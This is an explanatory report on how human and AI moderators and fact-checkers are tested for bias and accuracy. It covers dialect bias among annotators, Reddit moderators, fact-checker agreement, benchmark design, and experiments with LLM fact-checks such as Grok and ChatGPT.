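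They then trained a classifier on each data set. The first classifier marked as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Yet it was more accurate on AAE tweets, at 94% against 88%, because the annotators had labelled so many of them offensive that the classifier could match their labels most of the time by doing the same. A company that published only accuracy by dialect could have concluded that the classifier served AAE speakers better.

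According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets in 2019, and all five classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English (AAE).

The difference in rates could mean that the AAE tweets really were more offensive. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect, and acknowledge that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms. Their Mechanical Turk experiment avoids the problem by showing each group of workers the same tweets. One group saw only the text, a second also learned the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. Asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time in the first group, 33% in the second and 30%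 in the third. The wording of the tweets could not have caused that difference. It is less clear which group was right. Sap and colleagues note that some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues had 641 American participants rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. The square of that correlation, about a third, is the share of the variation in ratings associated with the beliefs. For posts in African American English, scores on the same scale had a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of racism, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and no significant correlation with ratings of offensiveness.

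In a second study, 173 participants rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post. More conservative participants rated posts in African American English (AAE) as somewhat more offensive and more racist. So the evidence that beliefs affect ratings is strong for anti-Black posts and much weaker for AAE posts. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white participants in the first study did not differ in how offensive they found AAE posts. A platform could therefore hire a racially mixed team and still get biased labels.

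Expertise may not solve the problem either. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research in which experts and crowd workers showed similar kinds of bias when labelling hate speech. Software can inherit these biases. In a pilot test, Sap and colleagues ran Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, on the anti-Black posts. Its scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of people low on it (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

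### Volunteer moderators on Reddit

Unlike annotators, moderators decide what other people can read. On Reddit, volunteers run communities called subreddits and can remove comments. In *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) used a data set of removed comments from 1.2 million users and estimated the political leanings of moderators and commenters from comment text and user networks. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own politics. The study covered more than a hundred subreddits, and Huang told the University of Michigan's news service that the bias was not limited to one side (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*).

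The researchers also matched users whose comments moderators had removed with similar users, and found that removal made people less likely to post about politics in the same community afterwards. "Significantly" here has its statistical meaning, that chance is an unlikely explanation. The team examined more than 600 million comments (Çıtak, 2024, *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*), and with that much data even a tiny bias would be significant. People who disagree with a community may also write ruder comments when they visit it, an innocent explanation that needs to be ruled out.

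Experiments can address that explanation by controlling what the comments say. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes research in which participants acted as moderators and could delete comments for or against their political views. Participants whose personal identity was strongly tied to the cause deleted almost 30% of opposing comments and about 16% of supporting ones. Those with a weaker attachment deleted about 20% of each. If this holds on Reddit, the most biased moderators may be the people who care most about a subject, who are presumably also the most likely to volunteer.

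Moderators can have interests of their own besides politics. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tested 60 classifiers built to uncover the unwritten criteria behind removals in Reddit communities. Given 50 artificial comments that contained the word "mod" but did not criticise moderators, 16 classifiers flagged all 50. Artificial comments may sound odd enough to trigger a classifier for other reasons, so the researchers also checked real comments containing the word and found high removal rates there too. An AI trained on such decisions would learn to remove comments that discuss moderators, and would score highly for agreement with moderators. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement between Reddit moderators, also covers complaints about moderation.

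### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers have more time than moderators and publish their reasons. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared fact-checks published by two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, between January 2016 and August 2022. They used software to search Snopes' 11,639 fact-checks for claims that PolitiFact had also checked, and found 749. The two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of these, or 69.6%.

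The researchers then read the other 228 pairs. In 98 cases, the rating scales differed, since Snopes has extra categories such as "scam" and "satire". In 59, the organisations focused on different parts of the claim, and in 57, the software matched claims that differed in an important detail. In 13, Snopes called a claim unproven while PolitiFact called it false, which Lee and colleagues attribute to timing. That left one real contradiction, over a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American.

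The near-perfect consistency suggested by one contradiction in 749 pairs depends on which differences one excuses. Leaving out the 57 mismatched pairs is fair, and raises agreement to 521 out of 692, or 75%. It is less clear that the 59 differences in focus should count as agreement. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. Deciding what a claim implies is a large part of a fact-checker's job, and a platform may treat "false" and "mostly false" posts differently.

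The comparison also covers only the 6.4% of Snopes' claims that both organisations chose to check, and these may be easier to judge than average. Most ratings on both sites were some form of "false", so their ratings would often have matched by chance.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided the selection problem by having three professional fact-checkers research the same 207 articles. Facebook supplied the articles, which its systems had picked out, for example because they were spreading widely or seemed likely to be misleading. All three fact-checkers chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7% (Fleiss' κ = 0.38). Their numerical accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 across all articles and 0.56 for political ones.

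Even if the majority was always right, and one of the three was right whenever they all differed, the average fact-checker would have chosen the wrong category for about 20% of the articles. Some of those mistakes would be mild, such as "misleading" in place of "false". The rate is still much higher than one contradiction in 749, probably because articles in doubt are harder to judge than claims that two organisations independently chose to debunk.

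### Crowds of ordinary people

Allen and colleagues also recruited 1,128 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each read only the headline and opening of 20 articles and did no research. The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers from each political side, then correlated these with the average ratings of the three fact-checkers. When participants could see which site had published each article, the correlation for groups of eight was 0.58, not significantly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. For groups of 22 it was 0.66, significantly higher than between fact-checkers.

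The crowd's ratings were compared with the average of three fact-checkers' ratings, which is less noisy than one fact-checker's rating and so easier to match. If every pair of fact-checkers has a correlation of 0.62, a fourth fact-checker should have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the first three. By that standard, the crowd of 22 comes close to an individual fact-checker but doesn't outperform one, which is still impressive for people who read a few lines.

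The crowd did best when the fact-checkers agreed with one another. In pairs of one article that most fact-checkers had rated true and one that they had not, a crowd of 26 rated the first higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% when the fact-checkers had been unanimous and between 74% and 78% when they had not. The method also depends on choosing the raters. Allen and colleagues warn that organised groups can flood a system with misleading reports if anyone can flag a post, but would find it hard to get into a randomly invited crowd in large numbers.

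### Which humans an AI has to beat

Whether an AI appears to perform as well as human fact-checkers can depend on the baseline. In the fact-checking data, at least two of the three experts agreed on 91.3% of the articles, and on those the average expert disagreed with the majority about 15% of the time. An AI that matched the majority on 85% of those articles would equal a typical single fact-checker, and the company could say so, but a platform that replaced the whole panel with it would get worse decisions. The test is also slightly unfair to the AI, because each expert's own vote helped to form the majority. A fair comparison would score both the AI and the individual expert against other experts.

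A platform should therefore compare an AI with the people it would replace, under the conditions in which they work. Beating a moderator who has a few seconds per post is enough to show an improvement if the AI would replace that moderator, but it shows very little if the AI would replace a panel that decides appeals. A crowd is a third option, and users may find a politically balanced one easier to trust. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers were biased.

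None of these studies measures how often paid moderators make mistakes in their ordinary queues. Mechanical Turk workers have no policy training, Reddit's volunteers follow the customs of their communities, and fact-checkers have time to do research. A company therefore cannot use any of these groups' error rates to estimate that of its own moderators.

### Unequal outcomes and slanted rules

People often infer bias from results, for instance when a platform suspends more users from one party than from the other. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 9,000 politically active Twitter users in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. During the 2020 US presidential election, users who supported Trump were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those who supported Biden, according to Slashdot's report on the study, *Social Media Sanctions Hit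 Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. The Trump supporters had also shared many more links to untrustworthy news sites, and the researchers argue that even an unbiased policy could have produced such a gap.

A modest difference in behaviour between two groups can produce a large difference in their ban rates, even when the same limit applies to everyone. Suppose the number of bad links that users share follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread, but the average is half a standard deviation higher in one group. If a platform bans everyone who is more than two standard deviations above the lower average, it will ban 2.3% of the group with the lower average and 6.7% of the other, almost three times the rate.

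In *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation*, Jiang et al. use two formal criteria for bias, independence and separation. Independence requires the same removal rate for both groups. Separation requires the same removal rate for equally bad posts from both groups. If 8% of one group's posts break a rule and 2% of the other's do, a perfect moderator satisfies separation but violates independence. To equalise the removal rates, the moderator would have to remove innocent posts from one group or leave up violations from the other. Jiang et al. found that YouTube comments were equally likely to be moderated under left-leaning and right-leaning videos after controlling for factors such as hate speech.

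The main objection is that somebody has to decide which posts are bad. Reason, an American magazine, anticipated readers' doubts about the word "misinformation" when it discussed Mosleh and colleagues' study. This objection is serious because a system can satisfy separation even when the labels are biased. Suppose two groups each write 100 harmless posts, and annotators wrongly label 30 of the first group's posts and 5 of the second's as violations. A system that copies the annotators exactly makes no errors in either group when measured against their labels, but it removes six times as many harmless posts from the first group as from the second.

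Mosleh and colleagues address this by having a panel made up only of Republicans rate the sites. Trump supporters still shared more links to sites rated untrustworthy. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found a gap in the same direction in Community Notes, a programme in which users of X write and rate corrections to posts. These results make it hard to attribute the whole gap to left-leaning fact-checkers. They don't show that Twitter enforced its rules fairly, since a platform could treat similar posts differently even if one side does share more misinformation. They also don't show whether it chose those rules even-handedly. For example, a platform that bans false claims about vaccines but not about some other subject will mostly punish people who are wrong about vaccines.

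Rules that are neutral in content and enforcement can still burden one side more. Bao and Liu (2025) built an economic model in which a platform removes only toxic posts, regardless of their politics, and users dislike content from the opposing side. In the model, removing toxic posts gives the remaining ones more exposure, which can discourage people, especially those in the ideological minority, from writing harmless posts. Critics could reasonably object to this effect, but it would not be evidence that a moderator or model had misjudged any post.

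A better way to detect misjudgement is to keep the post fixed and change only what the reviewer knows about its author, as the dialect experiment did. A platform could run the same test on its moderators and its AI by showing each of them identical posts under different names, profiles or party slogans and counting how often the verdict changes.

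## Benchmark tests of AI systems against human judgement

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with reference labels. Researchers run a system on the cases and count its errors. If human moderators judge the same cases, researchers can compare their errors with the system's. Many of these comparisons are biased towards one side, usually because that side supplied the reference labels or saw more of each post.

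### Setting up a fair test

The cases should be recent posts from live traffic, because a model may have been trained on older public data sets. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) acknowledge this risk for their own experiments in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Because violations are rare, the testers can include a larger share of the posts that users reported, provided they weight the results afterwards. If they take one in ten reported posts and one in 10,000 of the rest, each unreported post has to count a thousand times as much as a reported one in the totals. They should also fix the model version, the prompt and the threshold before they see any results, or they could keep adjusting the system until it does well on these particular posts.

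The panel that sets the reference labels should exclude the model and moderators being tested, as well as anyone whose labels trained the model. Panel members should judge each post alone, without seeing the model's or the moderators' verdicts, and discuss it only afterwards. Who sits on the panel also matters. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a test in which content moderators chose whose views a toxicity model should follow. They picked a more diverse group than the full set of annotators, and 14% of the model's decisions changed.

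The panel will still disagree on some posts, and the testers should report those separately. Suppose the panel agrees on 940 posts out of 1,000, and the AI gets 50 of them wrong while the moderators get 60 wrong. Depending on how the scorer settles the 60 disputed posts, they could reverse that result.

The AI system and the human moderators need the same policy text and the same context, including the thread, any images and whatever the platform shows about the author. If the model receives the whole conversation and the moderators see only one comment, the test mostly measures the value of the extra context. Moderators should have as much time per post as they get at work. A second round without time pressure would show how much of any AI advantage is due to the moderators' haste, which a platform could also reduce by hiring more people.

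Evaluators should report results separately for each language, group of users and type of violation, with an uncertainty interval for each. A model that catches 45 of 50 violations in Portuguese has a recall of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. With twenty languages and five types of violation, about five of the 100 comparisons would look statistically significant at the 5% level even if the AI and the moderators were equally good. A surprising result for one language should therefore be checked on a second sample before anyone acts on it.

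### When moderators supply the answers

Scoring a model against moderators' past decisions rewards it for repeating their mistakes. Platforms have millions of these decisions and may want to use them both to train a model and to score it. Suppose moderators judged 1,000 posts and got 100 wrong. A model that copied every decision would score 100%, while a model that made no mistakes would score 90%, so a company choosing by score would pick the model that copied the mistakes.

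Suppose human moderators label 1,000 posts and get 100 wrong, and a model is scored on how often it agrees with them. If it scores 95%, it disagrees with them on 50 posts, and its true error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. If the model was right about all 50, it repeated only 50 of the moderators' mistakes, so its error rate is 5%, half of theirs. If the moderators were right about all 50, the model repeated their 100 mistakes and added 50 of its own, so its error rate is 15%. No score on this test could show that the model is better than the moderators, because even a perfect score would only show that it made the same decisions.

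Suppose a model and human moderators disagree on 50 of 1,000 posts. If the decision has only two options, such as remove or keep, an independent panel can find out which is right more often by judging only those 50. On the other 950 posts, the model and the moderators are either both right or both wrong, so those posts don't affect the comparison.

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), which compared LLMs directly with professional reviewers, has a milder form of the problem. The study tested six models that can process images as well as text on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was brand safety, which means finding videos that some advertisers don't want their ads to appear beside. The videos came from three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Both reviewers and models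 judged only the first 60 seconds of longer videos. F1 in the table combines precision and recall into a single score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

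The gap between 0.91 and 0.98 looks small partly because about 55% of the test videos were risky. The published figures imply that Gemini-2.0-Flash wrongly flagged about 23% of the acceptable videos and the reviewers about 2%. If those rates held in a feed where 1% of videos were risky, a third of the reviewers' flags would be correct, compared with about 4% of the model's. Acceptable videos in an ordinary feed are probably easier to judge than those in the test, so both shares should be higher in practice.

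Scores also varied widely between topics, which the averages do not show. GPT-4o found 92% of the videos about drugs, alcohol and tobacco but only 64% of those about death, injury and military conflict. Levi and colleagues report that the models generally did worse on content in languages other than English. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer".

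The human score of 0.98 is probably too high. The reviewers labelled the videos themselves, and a senior colleague then checked a sample of their work. The score therefore measures how often the colleague accepted a reviewer's answer, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. In one case, every model correctly flagged a video about a fictional serial killer, but the reviewer did not, and the senior colleague had to correct the label. If similar mistakes went uncorrected, the study counted some correct model verdicts as errors.

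All four authors worked for Zefr, a company that sells brand-safety services. They concluded that cheap models and accurate humans should work together, and Zefr could benefit from that conclusion because it could sell both. They have published the data, so others can relabel the videos. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Replacing one annotator at a time

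Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test, a five-step procedure that needs no answer key. They developed it for researchers who want to use an LLM instead of people to label data, but it would also work for moderation decisions.

1. At least three people and the model label the same sample. Calderon and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 items.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining people agree with the model and what share agree with the person left out. Whoever has the higher share wins the item, and equal shares are a tie.
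3. Take the share of items that the person won and subtract the share that the model won. The model beats this person if a statistical test shows that the difference is below an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests at once.
5. Count the share of people the model has beaten. If it is at least half, the model passes.

The allowance, ε, reflects the money and effort the model saves. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the model would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

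Suppose the model, Ana, Ben and Carla each decide whether to remove or keep the same 100 posts. The model loses to all three people on a post if it disagrees with all of them, and beats a person if that person disagrees with the other two and the model. Every other comparison is a tie. The model disagrees with all the others on 10 posts, Ana on 6, Ben on 2 and Carla on 12.

| Person left out | Items the person won | Items the model won | Difference | Beaten at ε = 0.15? | Beaten at ε = 0.1? |
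|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| Ben | 10 | 2 | 0.08 | Yes | No |
| Carla | 10 | 12 | −0.02 | Yes | Yes |

For Ana, the standard error of the difference is 0.04, so the test statistic is (0.04 − 0.15)/0.04 = −2.75. If the true difference were 0.15, a value that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With the allowance for skilled annotators, the model beats all three people and passes. With the allowance for crowd workers, it beats only Carla and fails. With no allowance, it beats none of them.

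The procedure is a non-inferiority test with margin ε. The model passed at ε = 0.15 even though it was alone in its judgement more often than Ana and five times as often as Ben. Calderon and colleagues recommend requiring a larger share of wins when the stakes are high, but that would not have changed the result here because the model won against everyone. The margin is also widest where the model replaces experts, who in moderation are likely to handle appeals and other serious cases. Researchers who accept slightly worse labels bear the loss themselves, but on a platform the users bear most of it. For bans, ε should therefore be zero unless the platform can publicly justify a higher value.

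The test is also too easy to pass when violations are rare. If three moderators agree that one post in 100 breaks a rule, a model that removes nothing differs from them only on that post and passes easily, even at ε = 0.1. Calderon and colleagues propose an adjustment for unbalanced labels, which moderation would nearly always need. Bias shared by the whole panel is harder to deal with. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the panel's majority answer gets the best possible result, so a model that copied a prejudice common to all three moderators would not score lower for it.

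Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten data sets, none of them about moderation. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method, but success varied even within a data set. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape. A model's pass on spam would therefore be weak evidence that it can judge harassment.

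The test also assumes that several people have judged the same items, whereas moderators usually work through different parts of a queue. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same annotators label everything. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether the labels in the mixed panel agree about as much as those in the all-human panel. About 100 items were often sufficient. LLMs passed in about half of the real-world experiments, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. A platform would still have to send each test post to more than one moderator.

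### Scoring posts on which people disagree

Reference labels often come from a majority vote, which hides how close the vote was. A classifier can get full credit for a label that four of ten annotators think is wrong. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead scores each prediction against each annotator's stable opinion.

Some disagreement is only noise, because people contradict themselves. Let p be the probability that an annotator gives an answer other than their usual one. When the same person answers a yes-or-no question twice, the two answers differ if exactly one of them is unusual, which happens with probability

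r = 2p(1 − p), so that p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments collected by Jigsaw, a Google unit, some of which the same annotators had rated more than once. Where between 55% and 60% of annotators called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 0.176. The next step removes this noise from the votes. If a share v of annotators called a comment toxic, the share whose stable opinion is "toxic" is estimated as

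(v − p) / (1 − 2p).

If annotators split six to four on a comment, the adjusted share in the majority is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or about 65%. Gordon and colleagues then draw ten labels for each comment in roughly the adjusted proportions and calculate precision, recall and other measures against them. Even the best possible classifier would give this comment a label that about 35% of annotators consider wrong.

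The adjustment lowers scores considerably. Before it, one real classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.973, meaning that it would score a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 97.3% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). Afterwards, its ROC AUC was 0.726. The paper's abstract describes a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, but this compares two different classifiers, using the best published model's score before adjustment and the adjusted score of a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label.

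After adjustment, the real and hypothetical classifiers both caught about half of the toxic labels, but the real one had a precision of 51% and the hypothetical one 77%. The real classifier therefore fell 49 points short of perfect precision. Disagreement between people accounted for 23 of those points, and the classifier's own avoidable mistakes accounted for the other 26.

On other tasks, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach after the adjustment was 62.6% for judging whether articles were credible, 79.5% for rating adult content and 99.7% for identifying a word's meaning in a sentence. The credibility figure is a rough guide because it comes from only 50 articles and 26 crowd workers.

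A low adjusted score for an AI system does not by itself favor human moderators, because their decisions would also conflict with many people's opinions. Testers have to adjust the scores of both the system and the moderators. The method also treats every stable opinion as correct, including prejudiced ones. It is better for estimating how many users would agree with a decision than for checking whether the decision followed a written policy.

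### Systems that disagree with each other

The moderation systems a platform can buy give very different results. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and many ended with a call for hostility or violence. The average hate score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service, 0.569 for GPT-4o and 0.514 for Google's Perspective.

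These averages are more informative when compared within one system, where the scores share a scale, than between systems. Perspective scores toxicity, other services report confidence that a rule was broken, and a platform can set a different threshold for each, so the averages do not show how many posts each system would remove. OpenAI's moderation service gave an average score of 0.814 to sentences about Christians and 0.417 to the same sentences about "woke people", while Mistral's gave 0.970 and 0.943. A platform that used OpenAI's service with a single threshold would probably protect Christians much better than "woke people".

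Whether that is a mistake depends on the policy. Many rules against hate speech protect religion but not political opinion. Fasching and Lelkes gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, to see how each system applies the term. Their results show that the choice of system matters, but can't show which system best follows a given policy. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence such as "All [slur] are great people", while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. The school says the researchers are now comparing the systems' results with human perceptions of hate speech.

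### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Users of X can ask Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1.67 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot available on X, between February and September 2025. Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other significantly more often, 64.0% of the time.

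The chatbots' scores look less poor when compared with the professionals' score, which was also far below 100%. Grok fell 9.5 points short of that more realistic standard. The result is still unfavourable to the chatbots, because they did worse than the people they might replace.

Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok accessed through its programming interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. A good result for the underlying model therefore may not apply to the deployed product, which can have different instructions, search tools or length limits. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, a study of ideological bias in hate-speech detection, similarly conclude that restrictions in the deployed product explain differences between models better than safety training alone does. Testers should use the product itself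 and repeat the test after each update.

Community Notes are another possible standard. In a preprint comparison, Grok and Perplexity mostly agreed with notes that judged a post misleading, but called 21% to 28% of such posts true. Displayed notes are one-sided, however. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming that some of these posts were accurate, but X displayed none of those notes because its scoring code excludes them. A chatbot that called everything false would agree with every displayed note that says a post is misleading. A proper test also needs true posts, to measure how often the chatbot wrongly calls them false.

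The two systems also cover different posts. *Fact-check?* found that 84.4% of the posts had no note of any kind and only 968 displayed one. Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found limited overlap, at 7,745 of 69,157 posts (about 11%). For most of these posts, the realistic alternative to Grok's answer was no correction. Speed and coverage are therefore advantages, but a wrong answer also spreads faster and reaches people who would otherwise have seen no answer. An accuracy test restricted to posts with notes would miss nearly all of these cases.

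### Testing for bias with pairs of posts

In a paired test, such as the dialect experiment with Mechanical Turk workers, two versions of a case differ in only one feature. Suppose a model judges 1,000 posts, each once in standard English and once in a dialect. It removes only the dialect version of 60 posts and only the standard version of 20. The verdict changes for 80 posts, so the model is unreliable on 8% of them. The bias against dialect speakers is the difference between the 60 and the 20, which is 40 extra removals, or 4% of the posts. If dialect had no systematic effect, the 80 changes would split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 tests.

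Some models give different answers to identical text, so testers should also submit the same version twice to see how many changes are random. Each human moderator should see only one version of each post, since anyone who sees both will guess the purpose of the test. Testers can divide moderators into two groups at random, show each group a different version, and compare removal rates.

The choice of feature needs care. Adding "the author is Jamaican" to a post changes only one thing but looks artificial, whereas rewriting the post in dialect looks natural but can alter its meaning or tone. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested hate-speech detection by four LLMs using both explicit and implicit markers of ethnicity. An earlier version of the paper reports that the share of changed verdicts varied with the kind of marker and the ethnicity, and that larger models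 changed their verdicts less often.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), models associated speakers with personal traits and made decisions about them. Only 3 of 120 combinations showed no significant bias. In the association task, the larger of two models was usually more biased, the opposite of what Malik and colleagues found for hate speech, so a larger model isn't necessarily fairer. Telling a model that someone speaks a dialect often produced more bias than showing it text in the dialect, so one method can't replace the other.

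The biases in the German study matched human perceptions of dialect speakers, including the favourable one that they are friendly, which suggests the models have picked up common stereotypes. This does not establish whether a model is more or less biased than a typical person, and associating someone with a trait is very different from removing their post.

To test for party bias, a platform can compare a model's decisions on a post that calls Democrats parasites and one that calls Republicans parasites. It can also keep the post the same and add a party slogan to the author's profile. A platform should run both tests, because a model could treat insults against the two parties equally and still treat one party's supporters more harshly. The comparison works only if the policy treats the two versions alike. Swapping party names therefore works better for insults than for factual claims, since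 a claim that is false about one party may be true about the other.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four LLMs write 4,800 statements on 24 sensitive topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions that differed only in the stated source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others named an AI model or a person, in some cases from France, China or the United States. Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writing model and rating model.

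Agreement fell in all four models when the supposed author was "a person from China". The largest overall drop was 6.2 points, for Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On politics and international relations, its agreement was 24 points lower than when no source was given, and that of xAI's Grok 2 was 14 points lower. OpenAI's o3-mini dropped by less than 3 points, and Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. In one case, Deepseek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

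This is strong evidence that a stated source can change a model's judgement, because the text was identical. It is weaker evidence about moderation, because agreeing with an opinion is different from deciding whether it breaks a rule, and a fall from 95 to 89 might never change a verdict. The effect also varied. On the war in Gaza, Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person.

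Germani and Spitale tested no human raters, so their study cannot show whether people would have done better. The nearest human result is from the dialect experiment, where the share of workers who thought a tweet could offend someone fell by 9.5 points when they were told its likely dialect. This figure cannot be compared with the 24 points to judge whether people or LLMs are more biased, because it is based on yes-or-no answers about offensiveness, while the 24 points measure agreement with political statements. A direct comparison would require giving an LLM the same tweets, question and dialect information. It should also record the direction of any change, because the extra information may have corrected a misunderstanding among the workers.

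For moderation, the simplest remedy is often to withhold the author's identity. If the policy concerns only what a post says, neither a moderator nor a model needs the author's name or nationality. Some rules do depend on the speaker, such as those that allow members of a group to reclaim a slur. For those rules, the platform has to reveal the information and test how moderators and models use it.

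### What a fixed set of posts leaves out

Posts change faster than the test sets used to benchmark AI systems. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how the conflict set off a flood of AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled war images. A test set built a month earlier could not have included those fakes, and fact-checkers had little time to publish anything a chatbot could look up. Accuracy on claims that professionals settled long ago is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the first day of a war. Drawing a new sample every month would help, although the reference panel would sometimes have to wait weeks for reliable answers.

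Missing context can cause errors that the test doesn't count. The panel, the moderators and the model may all classify an insult between friends as harassment that should be removed, when only the two friends know that it wasn't. The test then scores the moderators and the model as correct because they agree with the panel.

People who want to get past a filter change what they post once it is running, so error rates measured on older posts may be too low.

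Benchmarks also do not measure what happens after the verdict, such as whether people whose posts are removed stop writing or whether readers believe a chatbot's correction. Two systems could make the same errors on the same posts and still affect users differently if only one explained its decisions.

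## Experiments with users: AI fact-checks, AI ranking and acceptance of automated decisions

An AI fact-checker can be right most of the time and still leave its readers worse informed. Suppose a reader sees 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, and believes 80% of the true headlines and 20% of the false. She is wrong about 20 headlines, because she doubts 18 true ones and believes 2 false ones. An AI then labels 9 of the false headlines and 5 of the true ones as false, and leaves the rest unlabeled. It has made 6 mistakes in 100, so its accuracy is 94%. If she trusts every label, she drops an average of 1.8 false beliefs (9 × 0.2) and 4 true ones (5 × 0.8), so she is now wrong about 22.2 headlines on average, up from 20.

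To detect this, researchers have to randomly assign people to see the labels or not, then compare what the two groups believe. Random assignment matters because people who seek out fact-checks may differ from people who don't.

### AI fact-checks and belief in headlines

In March 2023, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested how fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 affect readers (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023). Including a group added a year later, 2,159 Americans saw the same 40 political headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured Democrats and Republicans. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines, a second group always saw ChatGPT's assessment below them, and a third could click to reveal it.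 The group added later saw fact-checks written by a person.

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines. It called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. The 90% accuracy in the paper's abstract refers only to the false headlines. Across all 40 headlines, ChatGPT was right about 21.

The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's assessments than in the control group, but the 95% interval ran from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher, so chance could explain the difference. Discernment hardly changed among people who could choose whether to see the assessments. The human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points. Results for sharing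 were similar, with almost no change from ChatGPT and a gain of 9.0 points from the human fact-checks.

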